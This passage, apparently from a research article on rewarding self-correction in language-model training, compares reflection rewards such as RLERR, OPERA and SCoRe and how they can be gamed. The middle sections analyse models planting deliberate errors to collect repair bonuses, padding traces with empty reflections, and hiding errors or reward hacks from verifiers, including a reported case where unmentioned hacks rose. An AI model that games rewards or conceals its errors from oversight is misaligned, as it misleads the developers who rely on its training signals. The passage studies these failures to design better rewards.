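| 3–5 | Adds nothing, or finds an error without fixing it | Rechecks the pens, or corrects the notebook price but still uses 18 |
| 6–8 | Finds an error and fixes it | Corrects the price to 15 and uses it |
| 9–10 | Confirms the answer by a different method, or breaks a loop | Checks the change with 50 − 12 − 15 = 23 |

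In principle, this scale separates the real repair from the three kinds of failed repair in the earlier matched test. But checking a right answer by a second method can score higher than fixing a wrong one, so a model could get the top score without correcting an error. The judge also gives only one score per trace, so if the cap is read literally, one false check limits the whole trace to 2 points, even if a later check repairs the damage.

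The judge isn't given the correct answer, so it has to do the mathematics itself. This is a weakness if the judge is GPT-4o, the least reliable of the three models that Yang and colleagues tried as judges.

*REIN* (2026) describes a way to reward truthfulness without a judge's opinion. A program extracts the reflection's verdict ("correct", "wrong" or "uncertain") on the model's draft answer, and the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the draft's known correctness. The final answer doesn't affect this reward, so a model gets credit for recognising a bad draft even if its next attempt also fails. However, the reward covers only the draft as a whole and doesn't identify the step that caused the error.

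### A test of correcting another model's answers

Wang and colleagues tested RLERR on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the first answers, and 23.3% of them were right. A different model, a 7-billion-parameter one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then critiqued each answer and gave its own. The table shows the results at each stage of training, with the number of problems in brackets.

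| Critic | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.3% (1) | 6.7% (2) | 20.0% |
| After fine-tuning on its own critiques | 13.3% (4) | 3.3% (1) | 33.3% |
| After RLERR | 30.0% (9) | 3.3% (1) | 50.0% |

Corrections rose from one to nine, a large increase even for such a small test. The number of spoiled answers fell by one, which could easily be chance.

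It is less clear that the critic learned to find errors. After RLERR, it solved 63.1% of these problems without another model's answer to critique, so it could have corrected many answers by ignoring them and starting again. But before training it could already solve 55.6% this way, yet it ended up with only 20.0% of the answers right when critiquing. Training evidently taught it to use this ability better when critiquing, even if it did so partly by solving the problems afresh.

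A model that learns to correct another model's answers may also not get better at correcting its own. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of corrections, it got better at correcting first attempts from the original model but worse at correcting its own new attempts. RLERR trains on the model's own traces, which should reduce this problem, but the AIME test doesn't measure whether it does.

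### Checking whether a good answer becomes more likely

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, reward reflection in creative writing, where there is no single right answer to check. They start with a reference response *y*_ref, an example of a good answer to the prompt *x*. After each step *s*ⱼ of the trace, they compute how likely the model is to write that reference:

$$L_j = \log P(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_j)$$

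A step counts as a productive reflection if it contains a word or phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and raises this likelihood. If *n* steps qualify, the reward is

$$R_{\text{self}} = \tanh(n/\tau)$$

with τ = 2. The hyperbolic tangent levels off at 1, so repeated reflections bring diminishing returns. One productive reflection earns 0.46, two earn 0.76 and three earn 0.91, while a sixth adds less than 0.01.

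This reward doesn't depend on how much a reflection helps. Correcting the notebook price might raise the chance of Ana's model answering 23 from 55% to 95%, while rechecking the pens might raise it only from 55% to 56%, but each step would count once. There is also no penalty for a reflection that makes the reference answer less likely, so a model could lower that likelihood and then earn a reward for raising it again.

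OPERA would not apply this reward to Ana's problem, because Jiang and colleagues reward only the right answer in mathematics. Their results therefore don't show whether the reward teaches a model to repair errors that anyone could check. For writing tasks, a reference is only one of many good responses, so a reflection that led to a better but very different poem might make the reference less likely and earn nothing.

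For writing, the total reward gives 70% of the weight to reflection. The other 30% depends on how likely the whole response makes the reference, compared with the other responses in the group. When Jiang and colleagues trained with the reflection reward alone, the score on one creative writing benchmark was 68.6, compared with 72.9 for the full reward and 71.9 before reinforcement learning. They suggest that the reflection reward on its own encourages overthinking. Removing the reflection reward lowered the score from 72.9 to 71.3 on the same benchmark and from 49.8 to 41.6 on a text-generation test. The drop on the text-generation test is smaller than the reported standard deviations, which are about 10 points.

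### When a higher reflection score only means higher accuracy

Alongside RLERR, Wang and colleagues propose a measure of how well a model reflects, called the Effective Reflection Ratio. If *R*(*y*ᵢ) is the number of reflection keywords in response *i*, the ratio is

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Accuracy}(y_i)\,R(y_i)}{\sum_i R(y_i)}$$

where accuracy is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Every reflection in a right response therefore counts as effective, and every reflection in a wrong one as ineffective. If all responses contain the same number of keywords, the ratio is simply the model's accuracy.

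Two invented responses to Ana's problem show the flaw. Both recheck the pens four times. The first gets every step right, but the second gets the notebook price wrong and gives the wrong answer. If training then teaches the model its multiplication tables, the second response will get the price right the first time but still recheck the pens four times.

| | First response | Second response | ERR |
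|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Right, 4 reflections | Wrong, 4 reflections | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| After training | Right, 4 reflections | Right, 4 reflections | 8/8 = 1 |

The ratio doubles although none of the reflections fixed anything.

*First Try Matters* fine-tuned two models on traces with either one or six candidate answers, using the same total amount of text. The six-answer traces, which contain more reflection, led to accuracy that was 4.05 points higher on average. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

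Higher accuracy probably explains only part of the rise in the ratio that Wang and colleagues report. On AIME 2024, RLERR raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 55.6% to 63.1% and its ratio from 0.26 to 0.50. If both figures come from the same responses, wrong responses originally contained, on average, about 3.6 times as many keywords as right ones. Had that proportion stayed the same, the gain in accuracy would have raised the ratio only to about 0.32. The rest of the rise comes from the proportion falling to about 1.7. The model may have stopped repeating itself on problems it couldn't solve, which would be useful but isn't evidence that it repaired more errors.

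### Measuring what a reflection causes

A causal measure would compare what happens with and without the reflection. One would sample continuations from the end of the reflection, then remove the reflection and sample again from the step before it. If *V*_with and *V*_without are the shares that reach the right answer, the effect is

$$\Delta = V_{\text{with}} - V_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose Ana's model reaches 23 in 95% of continuations after step 4, but in only 62.5% after step 3. The correction then has an effect of 32.5 percentage points. Rechecking the pens would have an effect near zero, and a false correction would have a negative effect.

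In a related experiment, *First Try Matters* took correct responses in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, cut each one at an earlier candidate answer, and had the model finish. Fewer than 0.5% of the responses then gave a different answer from the one at the cut. The reflections after the cut were almost never needed, yet the Effective Reflection Ratio would count all of them as effective.

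The comparison has to account for the model reflecting again after the removal. If Ana's model nearly always catches the wrong price one line later, removing step 4 will barely change its success rate, even though step 4 was a real repair. Measuring the value of reflecting at all would also require stopping the model from reflecting later, for example by making it answer immediately.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples individual sentences in reasoning traces. Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty influenced what followed more than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. The paper also tests the effect of masking one sentence at a time. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that resampling takes a lot of compute. It adds that masking single sentences can miss information that masking other combinations would provide, which matters for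 repairs because a correction often takes several sentences.

The number of continuations needed depends on the size of the effect. About 30 on each side would usually be enough to detect the effect of Ana's correction. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900 on each side, which is far too many to run for every reflection during training. It would be more practical to check, on a few hundred reflections, whether the ones that earn high rewards also raise the chance of success. A person or a judge would still have to confirm that each successful reflection replaced a wrong claim, because a reflection can also help by adding a new idea to reasoning that contained no error.

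## Can a model earn these rewards by making mistakes on purpose?

If a reward adds more for repairing an error than it subtracts for making one, a model can score higher by writing a wrong answer first and then correcting it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded patterns more common. A few sampled responses with an easily corrected slip could be enough to start the habit.

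### When a planted error pays

Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80% of problems. It repairs 30% of its unintended errors but 98% of the errors it makes on purpose, because it already has the right answer when it writes the wrong one. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and changing a wrong answer to a right one adds a bonus *b*.

An honest model ends with the right answer on 86% of problems (80% plus 30% of the other 20%) and collects the bonus on 6%. A model that spoils every first answer it would have got right recovers 78.4% of problems that way, plus the same 6% from natural errors, and all of these earn the bonus:

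$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.86 + 0.06\,b, \qquad R_{\text{planting}} = 0.844\,(1+b)$$

Planting pays more once *b* exceeds about 0.02.

| | Honest | Planting |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 80% | 0% |
| Wrong first answers repaired | 30% | 84.4% |
| Final answers right | 86% | 84.4% |
| Average reward if *b* = 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.27 |

Final accuracy drops by just 1.6 points, so a developer who watches only that number could easily miss the exploit. The repair rate nearly triples, which would look like a success.

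Rewarding the first answer helps a lot. If a correct first answer also earns 1, honest play earns 1.66 + 0.06*b*, while planting mistakes earns the same as before, and the threshold rises to about 1.04.

Natural errors add the same amount to both sides, so the threshold depends only on the problems the model would have solved anyway. If a correct first answer pays *w* and the model repairs a share *r* of its planted errors, planting pays when

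$$r\,(1+b) > 1+w$$

Since *r* can't exceed 1, planting never pays if *w* is at least as large as *b*.

These thresholds assume that training responds to the average reward, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group. For example, suppose a group on an easy problem has three honest right answers and one response with a planted error that the model repairs. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 + *b*, so the planted response has an advantage of 1.73, whether *b* is 0.5 or 0.001. If the repair fails, its advantage is −1.73. On such problems, training favours planting errors whenever more than half of the repairs succeed, and keeping the bonus below 0.02 does not prevent this. Giving a reward of 1 for a correct first answer still works, because honest responses then receive 2 and the planted one receives less unless *b* is at least 1.

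### Charging for the break

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy called potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. In one of their examples of shaping gone wrong, an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Their remedy gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and pays for the change in potential when the system moves to a new state *s*′:

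$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If later rewards count in full (a discount factor γ of 1), the shaping rewards over a whole trace add up to the final potential minus the initial one, because the potentials in between cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. For traces that end, the proof requires a fixed potential at the end, usually 0.

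The validity probability from Gan and colleagues' verifier can serve as the potential. The table uses the invented values given earlier for Ana's trace. The last two columns sum the rewards for a step and all later steps. Ignoring normalisation, this is how GRPO credits a step when it uses step scores.

| Step | Validity | Change | Credit if all changes count | Credit if only rises count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
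| 1. Pens: 12 | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| 2. Notebooks: 18 | 0.10 | −0.88 | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| 3. Total: 30 | 0.13 | +0.03 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4. Notebooks: 15, not 18 | 0.91 | +0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5. Total: 27 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Change: 23 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all changes count, the trace earns −0.09 in total, so deliberately adding the wrong price gains nothing. If only rises count, the trace earns 0.81, and the step with the error gets slightly more credit than the step that repairs it. Step 3 repairs nothing but gets 0.81 under both rules because it comes before the repair.

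The total reward here is the final validity minus 1, so unlike strict potential-based shaping, it still rewards traces that end in a valid state. That is probably desirable, but because the total depends only on the final score, a model could still gain by making its last steps look sound to the verifier.

GRPO's normalisation can also undo the cancellation. Suppose the group contains Ana's six-step trace and a clean four-step solution that ends with a validity of 0.94. Their totals are −0.09 and −0.06, so the average change per step is −0.015. Subtracting this average adds 0.015 to every step, or 0.09 to Ana's total and 0.06 to the clean solution's. Both totals become 0, so the detour is no longer penalised, and a longer one would earn a higher total than the clean solution. Adding up each trace's changes before normalising avoids this.

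A bonus for improving on the first answer, such as SCoRe's α(*c*₁ − *c*₀), looks like a change in potential, but it starts counting too late. The break happens when the model writes the first answer, and the bonus measures only what happens afterwards. Lowering *c*₀ from 1 to 0 therefore costs nothing and makes a bonus of α available. Paying α for a correct first answer supplies the missing charge:

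$$\alpha\,c_0 + \alpha\,(c_1-c_0) = \alpha\,c_1$$

This is the earlier condition that *w* should be at least as large as *b*. SRPO's total reward already meets it, and CoFiRE protects the first answer by crediting it separately.

### The exploit in a real codebase

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report that this exploit has appeared in their own code. They don't say which reward caused it or how much first answers worsened, so this shows that planting mistakes can happen but not how common it is.

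The Self-Disagreement method trains a model to decide whether an objection to its answer is right. The model answers a question, then argues against its own answer in a separate context, without access to the reference answer. It then reads that criticism, rules on whether the critic's answer is correct, and gives a final answer. A correct ruling adds 0.4 to the reward. If the first answer or the ruling is unreadable, the whole reward is −0.75. The remaining terms add up as follows.

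| First answer | Critic's answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | 2 |
| Right | Right or wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |

A correct final answer normally earns 1, but it earns 2 if the model's first answer and the critic's answer were both wrong, because the model then has to find the solution itself. A model that starts with a wrong answer can therefore earn at most 2, the same as one that is right throughout. In training, the critic reached the right answer on 38% of the items where the first answer was wrong. At that rate, a deliberate error that the model repairs 98% of the time would earn about 1.58 on average. Adding the full 0.4 for the ruling would still leave this below the 2 that a model earns by answering correctly at first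 and keeping that answer.

One variant in their reward comparison does give the model a reason to make mistakes on purpose. It gives only 0.5 for a correct first answer and adds 0.3 when the model corrects itself. Being right throughout then earns 1.5, while repairing a planted error earns 2.3 if the critic is also wrong. Yet first-answer accuracy after 150 training steps was 70.6%, compared with 71.0% under the main reward, a difference of one question out of 327. The model may have found the exploit too hard to discover. Before training, Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in only 3.5% of cases where both its own answer and the challenger's were wrong, so it would rarely have earned the larger reward. This was a single short run, and a longer one might have given a different result.

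Abbasloo and Cheng checked for reward hacking in three ways:

- First-answer accuracy did not fall in the versions trained with a critic. They treat this only as a safeguard, since accuracy rose in every version.
- The final answer matched the critic's 69.3% of the time when training paid only for the first answer, and 39.3% to 41.9% when it also paid for the ruling. The gains therefore didn't come from copying the critic more often.
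- Fewer than 2% of answers were malformed in almost every version, so the models weren't profiting from unreadable output.

The first check could miss some planted errors, because a model's ability might improve faster than it spoils its answers. A better comparison is with a model trained only to answer correctly, which has no reason to plant errors. Trained that way, Qwen3-8B got 54.1% of its first answers right on nine benchmarks, and Gemma-2 9B got 37.0%. With Self-Disagreement, they got 55.6% and 36.9%, so it is unlikely that they planted errors widely.

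Both models were also trained with SCoRe, using a bonus of 10 times the improvement. A correct first answer earned 1, so being right twice earned 2, while repairing an error earned 11. On Qwen3-8B, first answers were about as good as in the other trained versions. On Gemma-2 9B, 32.9% were correct, compared with about 37% for the others. The lower accuracy could be a sign of deliberate mistakes, but there are more ordinary explanations. For the first half of training, SCoRe keeps first attempts close to those of the original model, whose accuracy was 27.0%. About 5% of Gemma's first attempts during SCoRe training were also malformed, and results varied widely between training runs.

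A model could also make its own critic weaker, so that its answers survive more often. Training never rewards the critic's text, but both roles share the same weights, so the critic could still change. Tests against fixed critics suggest this doesn't explain the gains. With the original Qwen3-8B frozen as the critic, the trained model's final answers were right 73.2% of the time, compared with 60.5% before training.

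### Paying only when the answer is right

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a related failure in a search agent with 4 billion parameters. The agent's reward started from F1, which measured the overlap between its answer and the correct one. The reward added points for grounding the answer in retrieved text and subtracted points for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Each term counted whether or not the answer was right.

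At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1000, this share had fallen to about 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the agent's answers looked well grounded. Training then collapsed at step 1302. When the maximum response length was doubled, training still collapsed, at step 1416.

Verma concluded that the fault lay in the form of the reward and that adjusting its weights would only move the problem elsewhere. The revised reward multiplies the behavioural terms, *B*, by a gate that is closed when the answer is wrong:

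$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

where σ is the logistic function. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It opens gradually, so a nearly correct answer still earns some credit for good behaviour. In a comparison run without the gate, the agent kept training but did worse. The gate can't help if almost every answer is wrong, because then it never opens. Evaluations of the finished agent also conflict, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

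The gate does not stop planted errors. A change from wrong to right always ends with a right answer, so the gate is open whenever the model collects the repair bonus. Gating shrinks the bonus to 73% of its value, which only raises the threshold at which planting errors increases the model's total reward from 0.020 to 0.028. Gating works against a model that collects behavioural rewards instead of solving the problem, but a model that plants errors does solve it, so the reward must include a penalty for the error itself.

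### Empty reflections and false alarms

A model can also collect reflection rewards without making any mistakes. OPERA, for example, rewards steps that contain a word such as "wait" and make a reference answer even slightly more likely. If a model added six reflections with no new content, each with a 50% chance of raising that likelihood, it would earn about 0.84 on average, out of a maximum of 1. A correctness gate would cancel this reward only when the answer is wrong, so the model could still collect it on easy problems, where reflection is least useful.

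M3-AD's looser rewards led to redundant reflections, as described earlier. Verma saw something similar in tool use: when only the correctness reward remained, the agent made many redundant searches that did not improve its answers. No term rewarded searching, so useless activity can grow even without a direct reward, and a penalty for each search or reflection may be necessary.

In a false alarm, the model labels a correct step as wrong. It might write "Wait, 3 × 5 is 18, not 15" and then restore the 15 a line later. A verifier that credits any announced correction could reward the second change or even both. Basing the reward on every change in validity, including drops, removes most of the gain. If the verifier accepts the false alarm, validity drops and then recovers, so the penalty and reward cancel. If it scores the alarm as a repair, validity can rise no higher than 1, so a model starting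 at 0.98 gains at most 0.02.

Self-Disagreement trains the model on false alarms, because the critic argues against both right and wrong answers. The reward depends on how the model responds, and the critic gets no reward for raising an alarm. Abbasloo and Cheng tested the result with seventeen challengers.

| | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Gemma-2 9B, before | Gemma-2 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
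| Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Ended right when the challenger was right and the first answer wrong | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

The trained models resist invalid challenges much better but also reject more valid ones. Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge that a model which refuses valid challenges would pass all three of their checks. The reward includes a separate penalty for refusing valid challenges. Raising that penalty from 0.5 to 2 increased the model's acceptance of valid challenges by 6.5 points but reduced its resistance to invalid ones by 5.3 points.

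When the original and trained models received the same first answers and challenges, the trained models were better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, so their lower acceptance rate is not just a general resistance to challenges. The lower rate is still a problem for a verifier that rewards repair, because a model that ignores valid objections will leave errors in place.

### Hiding errors instead of fixing them

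Penalising errors creates a different incentive, because a verifier can only penalise the errors it detects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence of this from reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Google analysed a training run to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. The figures below come from that analysis, as quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

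During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates any improvement in behaviour.

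In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop. However, the affected run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng also notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect may be weaker in other models.

Google's analysis concerns reward hacks, not arithmetic errors, but a PRM that gives low scores to wrong steps puts similar pressure on the text of a trace. If training rewards the average or minimum step score, Ana's model loses reward for showing the wrong price, even when it corrects the mistake. It could score higher by leaving out both the error and the correction. On harder problems, it could also skip the steps where an error would be easiest to spot.

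Rewarding changes in validity gives the model less reason to hide errors that it repairs. Ana's trace scores only 0.03 less than the clean solution, because the repair restores most of the reward lost to the error. If the verifier detects an error that is never repaired, validity might end at 0.10, for a total of −0.90, but if the verifier misses it, the model loses almost nothing. The model therefore still gains by hiding the errors it cannot fix, which are the most important ones to detect.

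## Does rewarding only the final answer already teach recovery?

An outcome reward reinforces a repair that makes the answer right, so ordinary training could teach a model to fix its errors without a reward for reflection. The evidence that it does is mixed. Outcome rewards improve recovery in agents that get feedback from their environment and in models whose training starts from a planted error. In ordinary mathematics training, most of the measured gain comes from better first answers.

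### How the reward reaches a repair

Suppose Ana's model writes eight traces for one GRPO group. Four get the notebook price right and reach 23. The other four write 18, and only one of them corrects it. Five of the eight answers are right, so every token in a right trace gets an advantage of +0.77 and every token in a wrong trace gets −1.29. The wrong price gets +0.77 from the repaired trace but a total of −3.87 from the three unrepaired ones. Training therefore discourages the wrong price and encourages the correction, even though only the final answers were scored.

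This works only on average. A needless recheck of the pens also gets +0.77 if it happens to be in a trace that reaches the right answer, and it takes many groups for these chance rewards to cancel out.

The signal for repairing errors is also weaker than the signal for avoiding them. In a simple model with one possible slip, let *e* be the chance of making it and ρ the chance of repairing it afterwards. The chance of a right answer is

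$$S = 1 - e(1-\rho)$$

Training adjusts logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities, and changing a logit has little effect on a probability that is already near 0 or 1. If the slip and the repair each have their own logit, the push towards repairing relative to the push towards avoiding the slip is

$$\frac{e\,\rho\,(1-\rho)}{e\,(1-e)(1-\rho)} = \frac{\rho}{1-e}$$

With an error rate *e* of 20% and a repair rate ρ of 30%, rewarding only the final answer pushes the model towards repairing errors 0.38 times as strongly as towards avoiding them. If the model repairs only 2% of its errors, the ratio falls to one fortieth. A model that rarely repairs errors therefore mostly learns not to make them.

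The argument also assumes that the answer depends on the written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that outcome training does not generally make the answer depend more on that reasoning. Models could solve many of the test tasks without writing any reasoning, so their accuracy could rise without any change in what they wrote. On such tasks, correcting a written error may not increase the reward.

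### What the starting model can already do

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the best-known early sign that outcome rewards can encourage reflection. Its developers highlighted an "aha moment" in which the model stopped to re-evaluate its approach. The model also wrote "wait" more often as training progressed, but that doesn't show it repaired more errors, because a model that keeps rechecking right answers also uses the word more.

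The effect also depends on the starting model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues gave a small Qwen model and a small Llama model the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The Qwen model, which already checked its work and backtracked, improved far more. The Llama model caught up when the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with right ones. Outcome training seems to strengthen habits that a model already has, as one would expect if the push towards repair grows with ρ.

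*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that outcome training can fail to teach even very simple sequences of operations when the base model is poor. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that answer questions about images, which so rarely correct a wrong answer that reinforcement learning has little to learn from.

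### Better first answers

The main evidence against learned recovery comes from *First Try Matters*, which covers eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH500. A language model marked every line containing a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of its marks in a sample. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

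The study also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Raising the share of fine-tuning traces that corrected a wrong answer from 0% to 100% didn't make the fine-tuned models any better at correcting their own wrong answers.

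However, the finding that under 2% of reflections fix an answer makes recovery look rarer than it is, because most reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to fix. The table estimates the share of wrong first answers that the models fixed, after subtracting the right answers they changed to wrong ones. The estimates are based on the study's accuracy figures, averaged over the five sets.

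| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers fixed, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |

These rates are still low, but they are far from zero.

The study also leaves out repairs made before the first candidate answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,700 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,700 after it, so the measurement excludes nearly three quarters of the text. If training taught a model to catch more slips in that part, the study would record better first answers. The results show that outcome training does little for reflection on a finished answer, but not how much it improves repairs made before the first one.

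### Changes of direction within the trace

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at the whole trace. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.1 model with GRPO and sampled traces every 50 training steps. GPT-4o then marked the traces in which the model dropped one strategy for another.

On MATH500, the smallest model changed strategy in 2.6% of its traces. Only 14.4% of those traces ended in a right answer, compared with 32.7% of the others. The changes did not become more common or more helpful as training went on.

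This doesn't mean that changing strategy does harm, since a model is more likely to change strategy when its attempt is going badly. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to 8, and some of the remaining gap probably has the same cause. Their detector would also miss a small repair such as Ana's, which corrects a figure but keeps the strategy. The training was also modest, raising the smallest model's accuracy on MATH500 from 31% to 35%.

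A follow-up test suggests that the smallest model could have corrected more of its mistakes than it did. When the researchers asked it each question again with an added instruction to reconsider, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. Some answers would change in any second attempt, but chance alone wouldn't produce about twice as many improvements as new errors.

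*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a GRPO-trained model's traces with wrong final answers, early errors usually carried through to the end. This is weak evidence about recovery, because traces where the model repaired an error would usually end in a right answer and so be excluded from the sample.

### Planting an error and watching what happens

A more direct test is to put an error into a trace and see whether the model recovers. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine reasoning models this way on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. The researchers altered one point in a model's own trace, for example by adding a wrong step, and sampled eight continuations. For most models, most of the eight continuations were correct on nearly every problem. The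 two strongest models stayed above 99% even with five wrong steps planted at intervals.

Recovery depended partly on the style of the trace. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace without changing its content, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any planted error. The models evidently continue in the style of the preceding text, including its level of caution.

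All nine models were trained either with reinforcement learning or on the output of a model that was. But the study has no results for the same models before that training, so it can't show where their ability to recover from errors came from.

In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) found much worse recovery. They replaced about a tenth of a correct trace with a misleading passage written by GPT-5. Four reasoning models then reached the right answer only 12% to 15% of the time on grade-school problems they had solved in four out of four attempts. The planted text probably explains the difference, because a longer passage written to mislead is harder to reject than a single wrong step.

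Two of these models show roughly what ordinary outcome training changes, because DeepScaleR-1.5B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after further reinforcement learning. Accuracy on unaltered problems rose from 58.7% to 67.9%, but recovery from a planted passage rose only from 12.4% to 14.3%. Both models fixed just 0.2% of their own wrong solutions when asked to revise them. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, and each model's recovery test used only problems it could already solve. Still, outcome training seems to have improved problem-solving much more than recovery.

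Li and colleagues then trained the models to recover. One copy of the model wrote misleading passages and earned a reward when they caused a wrong answer. The other copy continued from those passages and earned a reward only for a right answer.

Successes are rare at first. If a model recovers 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer and give GRPO no training signal. In a second version, the researchers therefore showed the model the original and misleading passages side by side and had it write a repair. The model then learned to produce that repair from the misleading passage alone. The table shows how often each model recovered.

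| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and repair examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 95.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 98.7% |

An outcome reward can teach recovery when training begins at the error, because the model can no longer avoid it. But much of this skill may be specific to planted passages. When Qwen3-8B revised its own wrong solutions, it fixed 4.2% of them before training, 6.4% after training with the outcome reward alone, and 10.7% after training that included the repair examples.

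### Agents that get feedback

The clearest before-and-after result in favour of outcome rewards comes from research on agents. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on multi-turn tasks. They could score single actions in two of the tasks: FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid safely, and DeepCoder-MT, in which the agent writes code and unit tests check it. They then put the original and trained models in identical situations, and created error states by forcing a wrong action on the previous turn.

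| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's next action better, ordinary states | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model's next action better, after a planted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after a planted error, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after a planted error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Single actions improved after errors but not in ordinary states, so a general rise in ability doesn't explain the improvement. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the agent became better at recovering but slightly worse at getting each step right, as the reward for finishing the task rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

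This is almost the reverse of what *First Try Matters* found in mathematics, probably because an agent receives a response after each action. A failed test reveals the error and often shows where it is, whereas Ana's model gets no outside feedback that 3 × 5 isn't 18. The extra turns also make a first mistake less harmful. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. Such an agent is a poor choice where an action can't be undone.

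### Judges rewarded only for the verdict

To recover without outside feedback, a model must find its own error, and outcome rewards can train it to find errors if its task is to judge solutions. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a model read a solution, reason about it, label every step as valid or not, and decide whether the final answer was right. Their method, TIPS, gives a reward of 1 if that final decision is correct and 0 otherwise, with no direct reward for the step labels.

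After training on 3,200 solutions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, and the non-reasoning version rose from 63.8 to 77.7. The non-reasoning version gained only 0.7 points when it had to output labels without reasoning first. This suggests that the reward works by improving the checks the model writes before its verdict.

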